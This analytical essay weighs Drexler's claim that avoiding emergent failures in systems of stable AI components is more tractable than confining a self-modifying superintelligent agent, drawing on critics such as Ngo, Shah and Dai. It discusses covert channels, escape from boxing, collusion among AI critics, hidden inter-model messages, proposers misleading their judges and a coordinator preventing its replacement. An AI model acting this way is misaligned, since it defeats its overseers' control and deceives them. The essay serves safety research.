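# Is Confining a Self-Modifying Superintelligent Agent Harder Than Preventing Emergent Failures in Systems of Stable AI Components?

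## The claim and the two problems it compares

Since the 1960s, people who worry about very capable artificial intelligence have mostly pictured a single machine that outperforms humans at everything. In 1966, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" and pointed out that it could design even better machines. He added that it would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) explored at length what might happen if such a machine were not docile.

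Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, starts instead from AI software that already exists, such as programs that translate text, recognise faces and steer cars. Drexler expects developers to keep adding such services, and to automate the work of developing them, until the collection covers nearly everything people want done. He calls the result comprehensive AI services. General intelligence would then belong to the whole collection and the process that extends it, and no single machine would need to have it.

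Drexler grants in section 11.7 that a collection of that kind can still go wrong, because some arrangements of sound parts could misbehave in ways nobody expected. But he writes that avoiding such behaviour in task-oriented systems of stable components is "inherently more tractable than attempting to confine or control a self-modifying AGI system". He says the self-modifying system "might by default act as superintelligent adversarial agent".

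The hedges "might" and "by default" mean that Drexler asserts only that a self-modifying AGI system could turn on its operators if nobody took steps to prevent it, not that every such system will. "Inherently" makes the claim stronger, because it places the difference in the problems themselves, so better tools on one side should not be enough to reverse it. "Confine or control" covers both putting barriers around the agent and trying to shape its goals. The comparison concerns only one kind of failure and leaves aside other dangers of AI services that Drexler lists elsewhere in the report, such as help for bad actors and addictive products.

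### An agent behind walls

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The term could refer to a level of ability, but in a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler observed that people use it to mean an AGI agent, a single AI system with general abilities that pursues its own goals in the world. He acknowledged that "agent" has no sharp definition, but he is inclined to use it for a system that is best understood as goal-directed and that plans and interacts with the world to reach its goals. A self-driving car is already a modest agent by that standard.

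The agent in Drexler's claim is also self-modifying, which means that it changes its own code, goals, learning process or weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts) while it operates. A program does not modify itself when developers collect data from many copies of it, then build, test and ship a better version. Finally, the agent may be superintelligent, which means far better than the best humans in nearly every field. A component is called superintelligent if it is that much better at one task, and such components have existed for some time. Drexler's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, at Go.

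Confinement, also called containment or boxing, means keeping a running AI system from affecting the world except through channels its operators allow. The term comes from computer security, where Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) applied it to ordinary programs on shared machines. Suppose a customer gives private data to someone else's program, such as a tax calculator, and wants to keep the program from passing the data to the program's owner. Locking the customer's other files isn't enough, because the program could store the data until its owner next calls it, leave the data in a temporary file, or encode a few bits in the bill. It could also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that a second program on the same machine could read a message from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of route, which was never intended to carry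 information, a covert channel.

Total isolation would close every route, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical, since even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead to list the channels and block them one by one, with the customer dictating what goes into each, but he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. According to a summary in Purdue University lecture slides, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that operators could close most of the channels with little overhead, but apparently could not close the covert ones without slowing the system unreasonably.

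The problem is broader when the confined program is an AGI agent. Lampson's customer fears that the program will leak data to a waiting accomplice, whereas the agent's operators must guard against any effect it might have outside, and it may have no accomplice until it finds one. Drexler, drawing on Bostrom, notes that a system that only answers questions might still recruit people as unwitting tools. Its answers would then be the dangerous channel, and operators could not close it without making the system useless to them. Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory between calls, a rule that an agent breaks if it retains its own modifications.

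Suppose a laboratory wants a probe that can orbit Jupiter, within a fixed mass and budget, and gives the whole job to one AGI agent on a computer with no network connection. The agent reads reference files staff have loaded, rewrites parts of itself as it learns what the job requires, and sends drawings and explanations to a single screen. Engineers read them and build the probe. If the agent has some other aim, it can pursue it through what it puts on the screen. It might persuade the engineers to connect the computer to a test rig, or design a flight computer with a function that no one asked for.

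### Services, and how they fail together

A service, in Drexler's sense, is an AI system that delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". (Lampson used the same word for his untrusted program.) A bounded task is one with limits on its scope, duration and resources. Drexler's stock example is translation. A system may need to know a lot of history or chemistry to translate a sentence well, but once it has produced the translation, it has nothing further to achieve.

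A stable component is a part that does not change itself in use. Developers can retrain or replace it, but they do so outside of use, and each version they release stays as it was when they tested it. Drexler writes in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that "a frozen model is stable." A frozen model can still have faults, which remain at least until somebody notices them.

Drexler sketches how a system of such components could handle engineering design, and the sketch needs only a little adaptation for the Jupiter probe. One component talks with the staff about what they want. Another turns the conversation into a specification covering mass, power, cost and the radiation that the electronics must survive. Several components propose designs and several others criticise them. A simulator tests the surviving designs and scores them against the specification, and a shared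 library stores the reusable ones. People choose among the finalists or reject them all. In the later essay Drexler compares this division of labour to the way institutions already run large projects such as Moon missions, which succeed even though no one person understands the whole.

An emergent failure is harmful behaviour of the whole system that comes from the interaction of its parts and is not visible in any part tested alone. For example, the proposing components might favour designs close to those in the library, while the critics look hardest at whatever departs from it. Both habits are sensible, but they can cause trouble together if an early design enters the library with a weak fuel valve of a kind that the simulator does not model. New proposals copy the valve, and the critics pass over it because it is familiar. Every approval adds another copy to the library, which makes the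 valve more familiar still. The system becomes steadily worse at catching this fault, even though no component has changed and none has an aim that the staff would object to.

Drexler writes that coupled services could develop unintended behaviour that resembles an agent's, which is more troubling than a faulty component. He calls for further study of the conditions that would prevent such behaviour.

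### Five differences in one comparison

The two ways of getting a probe designed differ in several respects at once.

| What differs | One confined AGI agent | A system of stable components |
|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | A possible adversary, searching for a way past its restraints | Accident, as with the copied valve |
| Change in use | Rewrites itself during the job | Each part stays fixed until developers replace it |
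| Number | One system does everything | Separate systems propose, criticise and test |
| Goals | Open-ended; the probe may be a step towards something else | Bounded; a task ends when its output is ready |
| Point of intervention | Operators restrain an agent that already exists | Developers choose the arrangement before they build it |

Drexler's slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), include a similar table. It contrasts distinct agents with networked services, an agent that improves itself with automated research and development, and a default tendency to seek resources and autonomy with simply completing the task. The features on each side go together because Drexler is describing two whole visions of how AI develops, but real systems can combine features of both.

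Suppose a developer trains one general system, freezes it, and tells it to advance the exploration of the outer planets for as long as it runs. Because this fixed agent never alters itself, testers examine the same version that later does the work. But it is still a single system with an open-ended goal, and it could look for ways to evade its operators' control.

Alternatively, the proposing and criticising components could stay in place but learn on the job. After each round, a proposer adjusts itself towards whatever got its last design chosen, and a critic towards whatever objections the staff accepted. There are still many systems, each with a bounded task, but the components the staff tested in January have changed by June. A proposer may have learned to flatter its judges while it was learning to design, and it is hard to say whether that is an accidental failure or the beginning of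 adversarial behaviour.

If each of the five differences had only two possible values, there would be 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and Drexler's sentence compares two of them. Evidence about one difference may therefore support only part of the claim. For instance, a finding about frozen models bears on whether a system changes during use but may have no bearing on its goals, so it supports the whole claim only to the extent that self-modification is what makes the agent hard to handle. Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

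Unlike the other four, the point of intervention concerns timing rather than the kind of system. Drexler speaks of "avoiding" trouble with component systems but of confining or controlling an agent. Yet developers could also decide in advance what sort of agent to build, or whether to build one at all. And a team could inherit a faulty component system that is already running and have to restrain it. A like-for-like comparison would hold the timing constant.

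### What "more tractable" could mean

Section 11.7 does not define "tractable". A reasonable reading is that one problem is more tractable than another if the same amount of work gives more assurance of safety. There are at least three ways to measure that, and they can rank the two problems differently.

One measure of difficulty is how likely a team is to end up with a safe system, given the same time and staff for either problem. Let *P*ₛ(*w*) be the probability that a component system stays safe after *w* units of safety work, and *P*ₐ(*w*) the probability that a confined agent does. On this measure, the claim is that *P*ₛ(*w*) is greater than *P*ₐ(*w*).

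"Harder" can also mean that one team needs more work than the other to reach the same assurance, such as a 99 per cent probability of safety. Lipner's objection to closing covert channels was of this kind, because he thought it would reduce performance too much.

Comparing chances and comparing costs lead to the same answer as long as both curves rise and one stays above the other. If the curves cross, the answers can differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing soon brings the component system to 99 per cent, after which further work adds almost nothing because the remaining faults occur in rare combinations of parts. Efforts to confine the agent go badly for years, until someone finds a method that reaches 99.9 per cent. A team with a small budget would do better with components. For a team that must reach 99.9 per cent, the agent would cost less, since the component system never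 gets there. The word "inherently" suggests that Drexler expects no such crossing.

The remaining measure is whether people can correct their mistakes. Lampson observed that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong outputs, whereas one that leaks data generally leaves no sign. Engineers who see a valve fail in testing lose some money and learn which valve to change, but they may not find out that an agent has copied itself off the isolated computer, and it may resist them if they do.

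Whether failures can be undone also affects how much their frequency matters. If each project carries an independent 1 per cent chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of getting through a hundred projects without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If staff can detect and repair every failure, a 10 per cent failure rate means about ten repairs over the same hundred projects. A component system could therefore fail more often than a confined agent and still be more tractable on this measure.

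The opposite is also possible. Lampson remarked that a misbehaving program may well get trapped by its own attempt to escape, and catching an agent this way would warn its operators. The copied valve might give no warning until several probes were on their way to Jupiter.

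## The case that systems of stable components are easier to keep safe

Drexler gives little argument for his comparison in section 11.7. The support comes from about a dozen other sections of the 2019 report, which cover how AI systems learn, what their tasks are like, how optimisation affects them, how developers can arrange them and how they improve. He separately addresses the concern that the components would collude.

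### Learning apart from acting

I. J. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by what it can do. Drexler points out that people use the word "intelligent" for two different abilities. A child is intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert because she solves hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming long-term memories, she could still produce brilliant solutions, and people would still call her intelligent.

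Humans keep learning as they use what they have learned, but software developers routinely finish training a model before anyone uses it. This holds even for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards during training and then runs without them.

Tests of a frozen component are therefore evidence of how it will behave later. Suppose the staff designing the Jupiter probe test their simulator on 3,000 past designs, picked at random from the kind it will be used on, and it makes no serious mistakes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 1 in 1,000. The staff can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower than that. For an agent that has since rewritten itself, the same result would describe a version that no longer exists. Freezing won't protect the staff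 if new designs differ from the old ones, or if a component behaves well only when it detects a test. But it removes one source of uncertainty, and the staff can reuse the simulator on the next probe.

### Tasks that end

A frozen agent can still have dangerous goals, so Drexler needs another reason to expect components to be harmless. He starts from a remark the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made to him around 1990, that a machine told to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom later generalised this as instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different long-term goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as surviving and gaining resources.

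Drexler accepts Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis but points out that it covers "a wide range" of goals, not all of them, and that Bostrom's reasoning applies to agents whose final goals concern the future. A translation system has no such goal, and making it more capable need not give it one. Drexler also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People usually cite it to warn that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible aims, but it equally implies that such a machine could have a small aim that it soon completes.

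How much this rules out depends on the task's limits. If a component has one hour to design a fuel valve, surviving until next week would do nothing for the valve, so the time limit removes the motive to survive that long. But taking over the rest of the laboratory's computers for the hour might well improve the design. Minsky's chess machine had the same incentive, even though a game of chess ends. The task therefore also needs a limit on resources, or a penalty for using them.

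### What optimisation removes

In section 8 Drexler proposes to charge that price while developers are still building the component. Optimisation here means adjusting a system until it scores as well as possible on some measure. A measure of the kind he has in mind could look like this:

score = value of the result − *a* × resources used − *b* × side effects

Developers choose *a* and *b*, and Drexler notes that the penalty for computing need not match its market price. If the extra computers would add 2 points to the valve's score and the developers subtract 5 for using them, the best-scoring component does not use them.

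Drexler argues that more optimisation makes an AI component less dangerous when its task is bounded and it is penalised for using memory and running time. Many writers on AI risk assume that more optimisation means more danger. Engineers who push a machine hard towards one purpose leave out whatever that purpose doesn't need, which is why a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers. Planning unrelated to the component's task, including any planning for world domination, takes up memory and running time, so strong optimisation should remove it.

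The weakness in this argument is that optimisation removes only what fails to raise the score. If a proposer's score depends on whether the staff choose its design, learning what impresses them raises its score. Drexler discusses a version of this problem in section 25, on AI systems that give advice. Let *q* be the probability that the staff accept a design and *V* its value if they build it. A proposer trained to maximise *q* × *V* gains from persuasion. A design worth 10 scores 5 if an honest description gives it a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, and 9 if a misleading one raises the chance to 90 per cent. If the proposer is instead trained to maximise *V* on the assumption that the staff will accept, the design scores 10 either way and the proposer gains nothing by misleading them.

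Drexler warns that companies competing for customers may reward the persuasive version anyway. The method also requires a measure of *V* that the proposer cannot fool. In the probe project, the simulator has to provide that measure.

### Places to intervene

Drexler assumes that trained networks may stay opaque, so he looks for ways to control them from outside. The approach goes back to *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), and the 2019 version sets out the methods available to developers. They can choose what information a component receives and what it trains on. They can train a small model to imitate a large one, which limits how much information the small model can hold. They can also restart a component from a saved state after each job, so that it carries no memory from one job to the next, and divide a broad task among specialised components.

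In the probe example, the valve designer gets the specification and some tables of materials, but none of the staff's correspondence. The staff reset it after each valve, so it cannot learn which engineer is careless or which excuse worked last time. Restricting inputs helps even against covert channels that nobody has found because, as Drexler puts it, a component "cannot transfer information that it does not have".

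Separate components also send each other requests that operators can monitor. A system that organises food production has good reason to call on services for cooking and delivery. If it calls on one that helps to synthesise neurotoxins, that request warns the operators, even if they cannot read the system's internal workings. A single agent with all of these skills would not need to send requests, so operators would not get this warning.

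A very capable component might infer things that nobody told it. Drexler grants this but argues that no one could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. This is reassuring for a valve designer trained on engineering data, but less so for a translator, which works better the more it knows. Developers cannot rely on ignorance to keep such components safe, so they must rely on the limits of the task.

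### Improvement without a self

Drexler argues that systems of stable components can keep improving through the development process. This matters because they would not be much use if they soon fell behind an agent that kept improving itself. In the process he describes, some systems search for better algorithms, others assemble and train new components, and others test them, while experience from use flows back to all of them. Each of these systems is also a product that the others can improve, so progress can speed up even though no component rewrites its own code.

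Drexler also argues that an agent could rewrite itself into a superintelligence only if it were already very good at AI development. Anyone who had such a system could use that skill openly, to build and test separate components, before the system had the broader abilities needed to seize control. He therefore sees no stage at which developers would need the sealed, self-modifying version.

Learning in one place has another advantage when a system has many copies. Self-driving cars that learned alone would each have to make the same mistakes. If *N* cars send their experience to one development centre, they gather it *N* times as fast as one car would. If the developers also fix each new error promptly, any given car has at most a 1/*N* chance of encountering it. Tesla was making roughly 100,000 self-driving-capable cars a year when Drexler wrote, and in a fleet of that size the chance would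 be at most 1 in 100,000.

In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler says this kind of progress is already under way. Researchers used to work out by hand the derivatives they needed to train each new family of neural networks, until tools such as Theano automated the work. Many of the tools that now speed up AI research are AI systems, which the same research then improves.

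In this picture, the collection as a whole modifies itself. It differs from a self-modifying agent in that people have the chance to test each new version before release, which helps only if someone takes the time. Drexler argues that supervision need not slow basic research, because people can set its direction and watch its results from outside the loop, and a new algorithm has little effect on the world until someone builds an application with it. Even so, a company in a hurry could replace components faster than anyone could test the new combinations.

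### Whether the critics would collude

In section 20, Drexler supposes that all these precautions have failed to produce trustworthy components, and that the systems answering questions are superintelligent and may deceive people to pursue their own aims. An obvious defence is to have other systems check the answers. Sceptics reply that the checkers would collude. Collusion here means that AI systems act together towards an end their operators would reject, with or without an explicit agreement.

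Drexler responds by asking what makes collusion easy or hard. The report gives five conditions, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) adds a sixth, about communication. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the components that criticise designs for the probe.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | How the staff could arrange the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part | Twenty critics examine each design |
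| The scheme survives if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Any critic can send a design to the staff |
| Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Critics differ in training and score points for real faults |
| Any system can contact any other | Messages pass through few channels | Critics see drawings but cannot write to proposers |
| Repeated rounds with visible actions | Single decisions, mostly unseen | Staff reset critics after each design and hide their verdicts |
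| Everyone knows how things stand | Participants lack shared knowledge | No critic knows who else is checking |

Suppose a proposer hides an unrequested function in the flight computer, and each of the twenty critics can spot it. The scheme works only if all of them keep quiet. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of success is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. For the attempt to be worthwhile, the proposer would have to value success more than seven times as much as avoiding exposure. The reset also makes collusion harder. People in a cartel keep to their bargain partly because they can reward or punish one another later, which a critic that remembers nothing cannot do.

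That result depends mostly on the critics being independent, so adding critics does little good unless they differ. If the twenty critics are identical copies looking at the same drawing, they may all keep quiet together, and the chance of success goes back up to 90 per cent.

Drexler considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems deduce one another's existence and settle on a common plan without exchanging messages. He replies that such systems would also deduce the existence of others unlike themselves, including hostile judges, and would conclude that conspiring was too risky. This is a good reply if developers really have built such judges. He quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who observed that the case for robust collusion rests on many implicit assumptions that nobody had yet spelled out. In an online exchange with critics, Drexler said that anyone who wants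 to dismiss a promising approach because systems might collude needs "something like a theorem". He has no theorem for his own side either, but he lists conditions that would make collusion harder. Developers have ordinary reasons to want most of these conditions anyway, since varied critics catch more mistakes.

The condition about communication is in some tension with another of Drexler's views. In the same exchange, he wrote that there is a strong case for letting models exchange messages that humans can't read while they generate and test proposals, because natural language is a poor medium for design work. He thought plans must at least be clear about what to do, because other systems have to carry them out. But if the proposers and the simulator exchange unreadable messages, the staff can limit which systems communicate without being able to check the content. Drexler called it "an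 interesting question" how to train systems not to hide messages inside innocent-looking ones.

There were no conspirators behind the copied valve, so none of these conditions could have caught it through fear of exposure. Critics with different training might have helped if one of them had known about that kind of weakness.

### Limits that Drexler sets

Drexler doesn't guarantee any of this. He worries that linked services could come to behave like an agent, because evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ancestors without anyone intending it. He expects unwanted interactions among services to be routine, and hopes that developers will learn from small failures before large ones occur. He calls for research on how to design stable and transparent systems and on what an accidental agent would look like.

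Drexler even finds the convergent subgoals in the collection as a whole. People keep software that is useful and doesn't break itself, so the programs that survive will look as though they were trying to survive. Competition improves the technology, and services that people value bring in resources. He calls these tendencies tropisms, a word biologists use for a plant's growth towards light. He compares the collection to an economy, which has the same tendencies but no will of its own. The comparison is a fair answer to the fear that the collection would plot against its operators, but it is less reassuring about harm in general, since people have trouble changing the course of an economy.

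The services could also help someone build the kind of agent that Drexler wants to avoid. A comprehensive set of AI services would include developing new AI systems, and a customer might ask for one that is autonomous and modifies itself. Drexler says that services would lower the barriers to building AGI agents, and that people will probably build them unless others actively prevent it. He is particularly worried about adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money. He also doesn't rely on confinement, because he expects competitive AI systems to operate outside any box.

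Drexler hopes that services will come first. People would then have superintelligent help in designing, analysing and monitoring dangerous agents when they face them. So in section 11.7 he compares the difficulty of two problems, and he does not say that solving the easier one eliminates the harder one.

### After large language models

Drexler had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services. A month after his report came out, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early large language model. Developers went on to train single models on vast amounts of text, and the same model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. In 2023, Drexler conceded that this seriously, though not decisively, weakened his argument that one general system would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He also thought that general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed.

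Drexler's new version of the idea was the "open agency", in which some models generate many different plans, and others criticise them and help people choose. Agents with limited tasks, budgets and schedules then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while separate systems monitor the results. He stressed that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". One large model could in principle fill any or all of the roles.

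That flexibility weakens the earlier arguments. A general model working as a valve critic can still flatter engineers and write malicious software, because nobody has optimised those abilities away. Developers can freeze its weights, keep its task short and restrict its inputs, so most of the case still holds, but the point about racing cars and buses does not apply to it. Using the same model as proposer and critic also makes collusion easier, according to Drexler's own table of conditions. He replied to critics that developers can create variety on purpose, and that "intentional diversity can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment". It is an empirical question whether different prompts and some extra training make two copies of a model different enough.

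Language models can play characters, and Drexler noted in 2023 that some of these characters had threatened people they took for enemies and talked of conquering the world. He wrote that agents built from such models were perhaps not the best place to start in developing safe AI. But he believed that developers could fit the models into an open agency, where the surrounding roles would limit the damage from any remaining faults.

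By 2025 Drexler stated the conclusion more boldly. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* opens with the claim that a guarantee of good behaviour from a superintelligent entity is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The guarantee is unnecessary because an agency can do the work without any such entity, and insufficient because careless or malicious people could still deploy something else. He still called progress on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) extraordinarily important, partly because it makes AI more useful for defence.

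In the same essay, Drexler made his argument about collusion a little more cautious. In 2019 he had written that successful collusion becomes less likely as the number of actors grows. In the essay he put differences in knowledge and role first, and said only that larger numbers can make collusion more difficult. The later version is better because the calculation for twenty critics doesn't hold when they are all copies.

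In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) reconsidered where dangerous goals would come from. Animals descend from ancestors that survived, so self-preservation underlies everything else about them. Developers select AI models for doing well on tasks, not for the models' own survival. Drexler likened this to breeding dogs or cattle. He conceded that models learn from human writing, which is full of people who want to live and gain power, and that models can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for it. He also listed other routes to goal-directed behaviour, including some kinds of reinforcement learning and corporations that use AI to maximise profit. He thinks developers can counter such tendencies by changing the training or architecture, which would be harder if the tendencies were basic to intelligence.

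In the other essay from that month, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that "trustworthiness emerges from task and governance structures" and doesn't require every component to be reliable. Accountants do something similar when one clerk approves payments and another checks the books. Drexler adds that no component is critical in a sound structure. The probe project falls short of that standard because every design passes through the same simulator and draws on the same library. To meet it, the staff would need several simulators that differed in the faults they could miss, and some way to settle disagreements among them.

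Drexler still lists real dangers in the notes to that essay, including systems that score well by means their designers never intended and systems that behave well in training while concealing other aims. He describes them as problems of engineering and governance. In *The Resource Frame*, he says structure removes some failures, reduces others and leaves some untouched.

He also argues there that people who think advanced AI must be dangerous have to show that every sufficiently capable system will become a dangerous agent, while he has to show only that some capable architecture stays under control. But a critic could claim only that most of the systems people are likely to build will be dangerous. The sentence in section 11.7 also ranks the difficulty of two problems, which is a stronger claim than that a safe architecture exists. One well-run probe project would prove that a controllable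 architecture is possible, even if every other laboratory found it cheaper to give the whole job to a single agent.

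## The case that the easier problem does not replace the harder one

Some of Drexler's first critics accepted most of his comparison but doubted that AI services would make the world much safer. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the ideas with Drexler over several months and responded in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought AI services could plausibly replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. He also thought a superintelligent collection of services was much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, than a superintelligent agent with open-ended goals. But he expected the collection to behave more like an agent than Drexler claimed, and people to eventually build superintelligent agents anyway.

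### Powerful parts or weak ones

Ngo's main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Both problems come up in designing the Jupiter probe. A component that designs only fuel valves is fairly easy to test. But a lighter valve might allow a smaller tank, which might leave room for a larger antenna, and a valve designer won't spot that. The staff could hand such trade-offs to a more capable component that understands propulsion, communications and the purpose of the mission. That component could go wrong in far more ways and would take much more work to test.

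Ngo's example of a task that is hard to divide was writing his response to Drexler. He had to keep an overall impression of the theory in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would form the impression and pass it to another that wrote the essay.

Ngo allowed that an advanced AI system might have parts. But he argued that people don't understand thinking well enough to choose the best parts or how they should communicate, so a system that learned its own divisions would outperform one whose divisions people had to understand. He also pointed out that if any part that does useful computation counts as a service, then each lobe of the human brain is a service, and together they make a person, who can be dangerous. Drexler's argument therefore requires parts with specific tasks that people know about, and Ngo expected systems built that way to lose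 to others. He also thought that many services would need similar mental faculties, so it would be more efficient to build those once, in a single system that picked up new tasks as quickly as people do.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar forecast in his 2019 summary of Drexler's report. He expected collections of services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, and integrated systems to replace them as computing power and data grew. As evidence, he cited deep learning's record in image recognition and language processing, where systems that learned the whole task had overtaken systems that people had assembled from separate stages.

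In emails that Shah quoted, Drexler called it an illusion that unified agents would be more flexible or efficient. He argued that a unified agent that designs probes still has to work out heat flow, orbits and costs, and that people overlook this complexity when they imagine it all inside one opaque box. This argument became much weaker after large language models arrived, as Drexler conceded. But he also argued that most complex tasks divide into subtasks that don't interact much.

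That seems to depend on the task. Engineers can specify the valve a tank needs in a page of figures for pressure, flow and size, but nobody could write such a page for Ngo's impression of a theory. So his dilemma is probably less serious for engineering than for research and strategy, where mistakes could also do more damage.

Developers could integrate AI tools through a shared model and still give each tool a bounded task. In the discussion under Shah's summary, a commenter imagined a language model that powers a translator, a keyboard corrector and several other tools. Each tool keeps its own task but sends its errors back to improve the shared model. Shah agreed that this was possible and said the main drawback would be opacity, because people would find it harder to read what passed between the parts. He also pointed out that an opaque, integrated system need not have long-term goals.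 If he is right about competition, Drexler's proposal may lose the ability to monitor what passes between components but keep the bounded tasks.

### Tools and agents

The writer Gwern Branwen had already made an economic argument against relying on passive systems in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI supplies information, such as a prediction or a recommendation, and people decide what to do with it. Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. Agents can act without waiting for a person, which gives their owners an economic advantage. They should also become better at thinking, because a system that has learned to choose actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to consult an outside source.

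Drexler can accept much of this, because his services may themselves be agents. A service that designs valves could run simulations, look up materials and decide when to stop, within an hour and a fixed budget. It would have most of the thinking advantage that Branwen described, without an open-ended goal.

Speed is harder to match, because having staff approve each design causes delay. In Shah's account, Drexler would have services make the decisions that need quick reactions and leave important strategic decisions to people, whose involvement should also improve results. That gives companies a reason to accept the delay, but only as long as people make better decisions than an AI system would.

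### The system that coordinates the others

Ngo expected that period to end. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice, or on how another system carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. Companies would then merge their narrow systems into one that makes and carries out decisions, perhaps with a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats under discussion.

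Even where people stay in charge, they need some way to combine a large collection of services for new jobs. Ngo thought a coordinating system would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning skill. He also thought its training might have to involve very long tasks, since it must carry out complex plans and observe the results. Suppose developers train a coordinator on the results of five-year probe projects. Anything that improves the result after five years raises its score, and that could include preventing anyone from replacing it in the second year. It would also be able to use all the other components.

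Ngo guessed that Drexler would propose building the coordinator from bounded services too. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* does describe coordination this way. It uses the roles from his open agency, and the plans include arrangements for how they will be revised.

The probe staff could do this by having one component draft next month's work, another check the draft against the budget, and a person sign it off. None of these components would be trained on the outcome of the whole project. This removes the incentive to stay in charge for five years, but it also gives up a source of skill, and a rival laboratory that trained a coordinator on whole projects might get better plans. Ngo foresaw that the disagreement would return to competitiveness here.

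### Safe planners and dangerous plans

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised another problem in the discussion of Shah's summary. Suppose someone asks a planning service for a way to cure cancer. Dai asked why the limits on the service would prevent it from producing a plan that causes human extinction, since that would also eliminate cancer. The plan could also include deceiving anyone who might interfere. Gaining power and avoiding shutdown would not be goals of the planner, but both could appear as steps in its plan.

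A person who read the plan could reject it, but Dai was thinking of someone in a hurry who removes the part of the planner that writes for human readers and sends the plan straight to another service that carries it out.

Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals now belonged to the plan instead of the service, and that this seemed easier to deal with. People could ask for a plan that interpreted their request sensibly, and check the result against a model of what humans approve of. He admitted he couldn't really say why this was easier. One possible reason is that a written plan does nothing until somebody acts on it, so people have time to show it to several independent critics. That helps people who take such precautions, but the user in Dai's example is careless.

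Peter McCluskey, another participant in the discussion, thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a task to give to software and would want people to divide it first. After rereading the report, McCluskey concluded that senior decision-makers would have a service that could produce plans with dangerously broad goals, and would probably restrict access to it. Restricting access works only if fairly responsible organisations develop such services well before anyone else does. McCluskey found that plausible but called it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

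Dai added, and Shah agreed, that the services most important for safety might arrive late because they depend on many simpler ones, and that by then it would be hard to limit access to the simpler ones. For instance, a company could be selling a capable planner years before anyone had a service that could reliably tell whether a plan relied on deceiving people.

### Time to prepare

Drexler's answer to dangerous agents depends on having time to prepare. In section 32 of his report, he argues that people could use superintelligent services to build strong defences during a period of "unopposed preparation", before they had to face a hostile superintelligent agent. Dai questioned whether there would be such a period. As soon as the services were good enough, someone could connect a planner to a service that carries out plans and give both access to the internet, or hire services to design an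 AGI agent from scratch. Either way, the agent would arrive at almost the same time as the services meant to restrain it.

Shah suggested, on Drexler's behalf, that such an agent would be little more capable than the services everyone else already had. Dai answered that ordinary policing and military defence should then be enough, and Drexler would not need to describe special preparations. Dai then found a different explanation in the report, where Drexler says that AGI agents, unlike services, will require conceptual breakthroughs. But services may need breakthroughs too, and Dai saw no reason why the breakthroughs for services should come first.

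Shah shared Drexler's intuition and offered some possible reasons for it. AI developers knew how to train systems to do well over a limited period, but not how to train long-term planners. Machine learning also seemed good at learning tasks and bad at explicit reasoning. He agreed that timing was an important point of disagreement and that the arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

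He also doubted that Drexler would count Dai's improvised combination as an AGI agent. Nobody has trained the whole system to pursue one goal, so its operator can still read the plans or change the request. This helps an operator who wants to keep control, but it does little to protect anyone else if the operator wants the system to do harm.

Recent evidence weakens the intuition about reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, going from 27 hours to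 a working year of 2,000 hours would take a little over six doublings, or less than two years. Time horizons don't measure a system's goals, but they suggest that long-term planning need not arrive much later than other abilities.

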